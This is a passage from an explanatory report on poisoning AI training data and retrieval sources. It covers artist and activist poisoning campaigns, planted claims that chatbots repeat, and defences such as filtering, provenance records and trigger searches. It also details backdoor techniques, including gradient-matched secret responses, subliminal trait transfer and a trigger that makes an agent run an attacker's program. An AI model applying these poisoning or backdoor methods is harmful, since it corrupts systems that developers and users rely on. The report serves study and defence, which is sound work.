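The attacks on Gmail were clearly aimed at training data. Elie Bursztein, then a head of anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammer groups had reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could see these reports arrive, so his account is good evidence that spammers tried to mislead the filter, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

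Artists have used poisoning to defend their work. Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago, alters an image so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model that trains on it associates the caption with something else, much as in a feature collision. In 2023 its developers, Shawn Shan and colleagues, reported from experiments in which they poisoned models themselves that fewer than 100 such images could change what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws for a chosen prompt. It is unknown whether the images artists have since posted online changed any company's model. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article on the technology site MakeUseOf, notes that the broad effectiveness of such tools cannot be proven, since most AI companies rarely comment on them and clean their data before training.

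Some website owners use a cruder method and trap crawlers in endless mazes of links. Rambler describes Nepenthes, which feeds crawlers meaningless text, and internet company Cloudflare's similar product, AI Labyrinth, which the publishers AP and Condé Nast use. These traps mainly waste a crawler's time. The text could affect a model only if it passed the developer's filters.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to its website. It supplies links to faulty data, which website owners can hide in their pages for crawlers to find. The data is program code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Futurism, which cites an interview that a member gave to the technology site The Register. The member also said that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. Futurism reports no affected model,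 and says it remains to be seen how many sites will take part and whether companies can easily remove the data.

Poison Fountain's task is harder than planting a backdoor. Its faulty code has no trigger, so the attack is indiscriminate, and the damage probably depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, as in the experiments of Halder and colleagues. A few hundred web pages are therefore unlikely to make a large model noticeably worse at programming.

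### False text that a chatbot retrieves

Many chatbots and AI search tools use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages while answering and add the text to the model's input. A false page can then change an answer at once without changing the model's parameters. The error can disappear if the page does, whereas a poisoned model keeps the error until someone retrains it.

News reports often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting a page that a chatbot retrieves when it answers. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page, because a day is far too short for a developer to crawl a page, filter it, train a model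 on it and release the model.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the story partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent news in the hope that AI models will repeat it, and partly to the software's mistakes in combining sources. The forum started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. To show that the forum had poisoned one of these models, someone would have to get the same claim from it with web search switched off, and Dellinger reports no such test.

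Retrieval is also much easier to manipulate than training. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* describes a 2026 study by Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov at Cornell University, in which about 13 words in a user's post could be enough to make an AI agent consistently repeat a planted claim. The text works best if it closely resembles the question the attacker expects people to ask. Content from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia appeared in the answers to about half the queries. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its product therefore has little reason to post comments on 260,000 pages and wait for a new model to be trained on them.

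The same posts can still enter training data later. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* reports that Reddit signed an agreement in February 2024 that lets Google train models on its users' posts, and that it has a similar agreement with OpenAI. But a developer can exclude r/poisonai by name, so the false claims most likely to get through are those that spread to ordinary forums and news articles.

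The Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites, is harder to classify. It publishes large numbers of similar articles, apparently to influence chatbots, a practice called "LLM grooming". Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told the Polish Press Agency that popular models repeated the network's claims in up to 33% of cases around the start of 2025. Forsal.pl, which published his remarks, attributes the figure to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

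NewsGuard tested finished chatbots, and this cannot show whether a false answer came from training or retrieval. Some answers linked to the network's own articles, which suggests retrieval. The articles may also have influenced training, since crawlers can collect them, but the 33% figure is not evidence that they did. Researchers could check this by testing the models without web access, or by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the articles.

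### Poisoning as protest

Supporters of poisoning argue that AI companies take people's work without permission and that other remedies are too slow or too weak. In an essay that Stuff (2026) republished from The Conversation, three academics at Monash University compare poisoning to older forms of sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. They argue that it may count as civil disobedience if companies violate people's rights with the state's approval, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who saw civil disobedience as a stabilising force in a constitutional system. They acknowledge that poisoning may be a crime under US or UK computer misuse laws. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, defends artists' use of poisoning as a response to a violation of their moral rights. The member of Poison Fountain who spoke to The Register says that AI has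 spread too widely to stop, so only "weapons" are left.

Rawls also required civil disobedience to be public, because its purpose is to persuade the majority that a law or policy is unjust. Data poisoning works best when nobody notices it, so the comparison with civil disobedience fits a well-publicised campaign better than a hidden backdoor.

The main objection is that poisoning harms people who have no part in the dispute. The Monash academics themselves warn that users trust AI systems too much, so making the answers worse could add to the harm that the protesters oppose. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate models, but doubts that this is resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

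The strength of this objection depends on the method. An artist who uses Nightshade alters only their own pictures, and a developer can avoid the damage by not training on them. If the attack works, some users of the image generator get a wrong picture. Poison Fountain spreads faulty code that could end up in software whose users have never heard of the project and cannot avoid the harm by respecting copyright. False medical advice would be even worse than faulty code.

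A campaign to make AI models worse in general could also do more damage to a hospital's system than to the large commercial models it was meant for. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter and review the data, while the specialised systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Small datasets are also more exposed to indiscriminate poison. Large developers do filter more, but the comment experiment shows how text can get through such filters as part of an otherwise good page.

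## Protecting language-model training data, 2025–2026

A developer can stop a backdoor without removing every poisoned document. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that left fewer than 100 in the data would have stopped it.

### What an imperfect filter achieves

Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1% of the clean ones. The filter discards 225 poisoned documents and about 2.6 million clean ones, leaving 25 poisoned documents, which are too few for the gibberish backdoor. Losing 1% of the clean text does little harm if the losses are spread evenly, but more if they are mainly in one kind of text, such as pages in a rare language.

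An attacker who expects this filter can plant 2,500 documents, so that 250 get through. If the filter catches a fraction r of the poison, the attacker has to plant

250 / (1 − r)

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant |
|---|---|
| none | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

With even a mediocre filter, an attacker therefore needs ten times as many pages. An attacker who posts comments would need about 63,000 pages with comments instead of 6,300.

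A filter tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, whereas the formula assumes that it misses poisoned documents at random. An attacker who finds a wording that passes the filter can use it in every poisoned document, and then 250 documents are enough again. Filtering therefore gives no guarantee. Partition aggregation does, but it would require training hundreds of separate language models.

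Souly and colleagues point out that the developer has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can adapt the inspection afterwards. A filter invented next year can still find documents planted this year, if the developer applies it before training the next model.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program. They argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, but their results for one of their two triggers, a string of rare characters, are more encouraging. Reducing the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a 90% filter would, cut the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and they did not repeat the test with the other trigger, an ordinary file path, which was far more effective.

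### Why quality filters and deduplication miss poison

Developers of language models designed their existing filters for purposes other than detecting poisoning. A quality classifier learns from examples of text that developers want, such as encyclopedia articles or educational pages, and gives high scores to documents that resemble them. It doesn't check whether a document is true or why somebody wrote it. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia and inserted it into a saved web page. The altered page's quality score was about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

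Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to the survival of planted comments in tests by Graf and colleagues. It should stop an attacker who publishes the same page thousands of times, but an attacker can use a language model to write a different text each time. Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 technical topics with 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages, enough for 500,000 different documents. All the documents stated the same rule, but a program that looks for copied text would have had little to match.

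Quality filters can still remove crude poison. A classifier trained to select well-written text might have rejected many of the 250 gibberish documents, but Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training data. The backdoor with the best evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough may therefore also be one of the easiest to filter out.

### A response that never appears in the data

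A developer could instead search the data for the behaviour an attacker might want to plant, but such a search can miss poisoning. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their text, but an attacker could use the same method.

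The secret prompt consists of 256 random tokens, and the response is a short random sequence. Training on the two together would move the model's parameters in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The dataset owner looks for a different text p that would move them in almost the same direction:

choose p to maximise cos( gradient for the secret prompt and response, gradient for p )

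The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical. Because a token can't change gradually, the method assigns each position in p a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities in small steps, then draws a token for each position. The owner scatters the resulting texts through the dataset.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. They checked whether each token of the secret response was among the 20 that the model ranked most likely. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, an unpoisoned model would pass this check for about one token in 2,500. The largest model passed so often that the probability of a coincidence was about 1 in 10^55. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, a model can rank a token among its 20 most likely and still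 rarely produce it, so this test is easier to pass than the usual measure of attack success.

The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, although Graf and colleagues describe this kind of poison as benign-looking. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on the texts, it rated all of them as low quality, so an ordinary quality filter would have stopped this version of the attack. The attacker must also know the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the model's design, and must train a model to compute the gradients. The researchers did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their result still shows that developers cannot rely on a search for the harmful response.

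### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires a preference from another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
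2. Delete every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal. It may now say "cat" more often than before.

A reviewer would find no mention of cats in the numbers. But the original effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost vanished when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the developer's base model, or access to a model derived from it.

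Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared base model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters W₀ unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r sets the size of the added matrices, and α scales their effect. The student acquired the preference most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained every parameter. The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it named them 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty one.

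An attacker cannot choose these settings, so the method is an unreliable way to poison someone else's model. Nief and colleagues could not examine the effect as closely in OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

### Language-model judges and paraphrasing as filters

Draganov and colleagues developed a related attack that does not need a shared base model. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a wide range of ordinary questions concisely. They then deleted any answer that matched one of about 100 text patterns for the target. They also told GPT-5.1-mini about the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and deleted any answer in which it detected a positive attitude to the target even once. The surviving examples look like training in concise answering, such as one that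 describes an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…". Models trained on concise answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named the target. To test defences, they gave GPT-5.1-mini a full description of the attack, including the target, and had it filter the data. In a separate test, it rewrote every answer. For comparison, they removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows how often the resulting models named the target when the answers came from Gemma 3.

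| Model | Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

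Paraphrasing lowered the average from 58% to 36%, which clearly weakens this attack without stopping it. The judge lowered it only to 51%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Spectral signatures did no better than the judge. After that filter, GPT-4.1 mini still named the target between 36% and 78% of the time.

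The informed judge detected at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. This low rate is less surprising given that the attackers had already used the same model to delete the examples it flagged as suspicious. The test shows how poorly a filter works when the attacker can run it first. Another judge might have detected more, and Draganov and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

The judges caught all the poisoned examples in five other datasets, where nobody had screened the poison in this way. One of these datasets had a conspicuous trigger word, and two had messages hidden in ordinary-looking answers. For four of the five, the judge had a description of the attack. Filters without such a description can do much worse on harmless-looking text. In tests by Furukawa and Oprea, the best F1 score was 0.378.

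The attack on GPT-4.1 also needed far more poison than a single contributor could normally supply. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. This is probably because this version of the attack has no trigger, so honest answers to similar questions counteract the preference. A version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples among 50,000. These results are a warning to developers who get a whole dataset from one supplier or one model, but they do not show that a few invisible examples can corrupt a large dataset from many contributors.

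### Records of origin

A record of where a document came from can help even when the poison looks harmless. Hashes can also help when a trusted first copy exists. For other web text, a developer could give more weight to sources with a reputation to lose and less to anonymous pages. However, this could underweight the web's rarer knowledge, much of which comes from little-known sites.

One record for a whole page is not enough if strangers can add to the page, because a comment on a respected news site would inherit the site's reputation. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest flagging pages that accept comments from people without an account. By their counts, this would flag only about 0.8% of crawled pages, but it would miss an attacker who opens Sybil accounts.

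They also suggest handling comments separately from the rest of the page. A developer could delete them before extracting the text, or filter them more strictly. Recognising comments should be fairly easy on many sites, since 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress. But on a forum or a question-and-answer site, users' contributions are the main content, and deleting them would remove text that a model can learn a lot from.

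Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as higher risk. This could expose a sudden campaign across many sites. However, every active discussion has new comments, so the rule would flag much honest text. A patient attacker could also evade the rule by leaving a comment online until it is no longer new. Graf and colleagues did not test any of their proposals, so how much poison they would remove is still unknown.

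Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post, or looking for repetitive comments. Of the pages where Graf and colleagues found open comment forms, 79% use WordPress. If WordPress required commenters to have an account by default, and site owners kept that setting, most of these forms would close to anonymous commenters.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency CISA published jointly with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends tracking where data comes from and verifying it with hashes and digital signatures. This guidance and the NIST taxonomy of the same year are advisory. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act sets out a legal duty, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Once it applies, these systems must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond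 to attacks on their training data. The article does not specify how much poisoned data a developer must be able to detect.

Outsiders can examine a developer's precautions in detail only if the developer publishes them. The sources and filtering tools for the open datasets of OLMo, DCLM and FineWeb are disclosed, which helps both researchers and attackers. The largest AI companies may crawl and filter data differently, so measurements on open datasets may not apply to their models.

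### Rewriting the text

A developer who rewrites web text with a language model can remove poison without identifying it. In the test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting nearly always destroyed random characters, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in only 1% of documents. But rewriting left most of the claims about brands intact.

A faithful paraphrase is meant to preserve a text's claims, so paraphrasing cannot be relied on to remove a false claim written in good prose. Hu and colleagues stated their rule about file paths in documents of this kind, but they did not test whether the rule survives rewriting.

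Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, because a language model has to generate about as much text as the developer wants to keep. It creates a new risk too, because if the rewriting model has a hidden preference, all the rewritten text comes from a biased source, much as in the experiments of Draganov and colleagues. They used an explicit instruction to put the preference into the text, so it is unclear whether a preference acquired in training would spread as easily.

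### Training on clean data afterwards

Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor but not the one triggered by file paths, so developers can't assume that training they do for other reasons will remove the poison.

Training designed to remove backdoors may work better. Matsuoka describes tests of targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. The method removed backdoors more effectively, even when the researchers did not use the trigger. These results apply only to the models and attacks tested. The developer also needs some idea of which bad behaviour to provoke.

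### Searching trained models for triggers

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. If the search reveals the trigger, the developer can find the training documents that contain it and remove their source before training the next model.

A method described by Matsuoka relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention (the weight it gives to different parts of its input). It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a method with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, whose wording varies, the method found a working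 trigger for most of the six models tested. All the tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would give the search fewer clues.

How well a search recovers a backdoor's trigger depends heavily on how it generates candidates. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, compared four methods. One ranked a list of candidate strings by how often each produced the harmful behaviour, and it recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The other three used gradients to construct a prompt and never recovered the trigger. They found strings that jailbreak the model in general, so a developer could mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted one.

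A ranking can find a trigger only if it is on the list. A developer could test every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but not the more than 100 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. The developer also has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. Some of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or became easier to jailbreak even without the trigger, which might lead a developer to investigate. Hu and colleagues' agents showed no such change in their ordinary abilities.

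*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method returned phrases about deployment, such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would give a person a good idea of what to try next.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka cites linear probes (simple classifiers) that detected when a model was about to act on its backdoor. Their AUROC was above 99%, so they almost always scored an input that set off the backdoor higher than one that did not. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build some of these probes, but they had planted the backdoors themselves.

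*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the signal for this switch travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a defence that probes those layers for signs of French would miss it.

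Asking a model about its preferences is much simpler. Draganov and colleagues questioned models they had trained to favour Ronald Reagan, and GPT-5 judged that "something is off" in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, whether or not the preference depended on a trigger.

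Hu and colleagues consider checking what an agent does more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit it to approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. A rule against downloading and immediately running unknown programs would block their attack whichever trigger set it off. The rule would not stop a chatbot from recommending the wrong car, because that answer involves no forbidden action.
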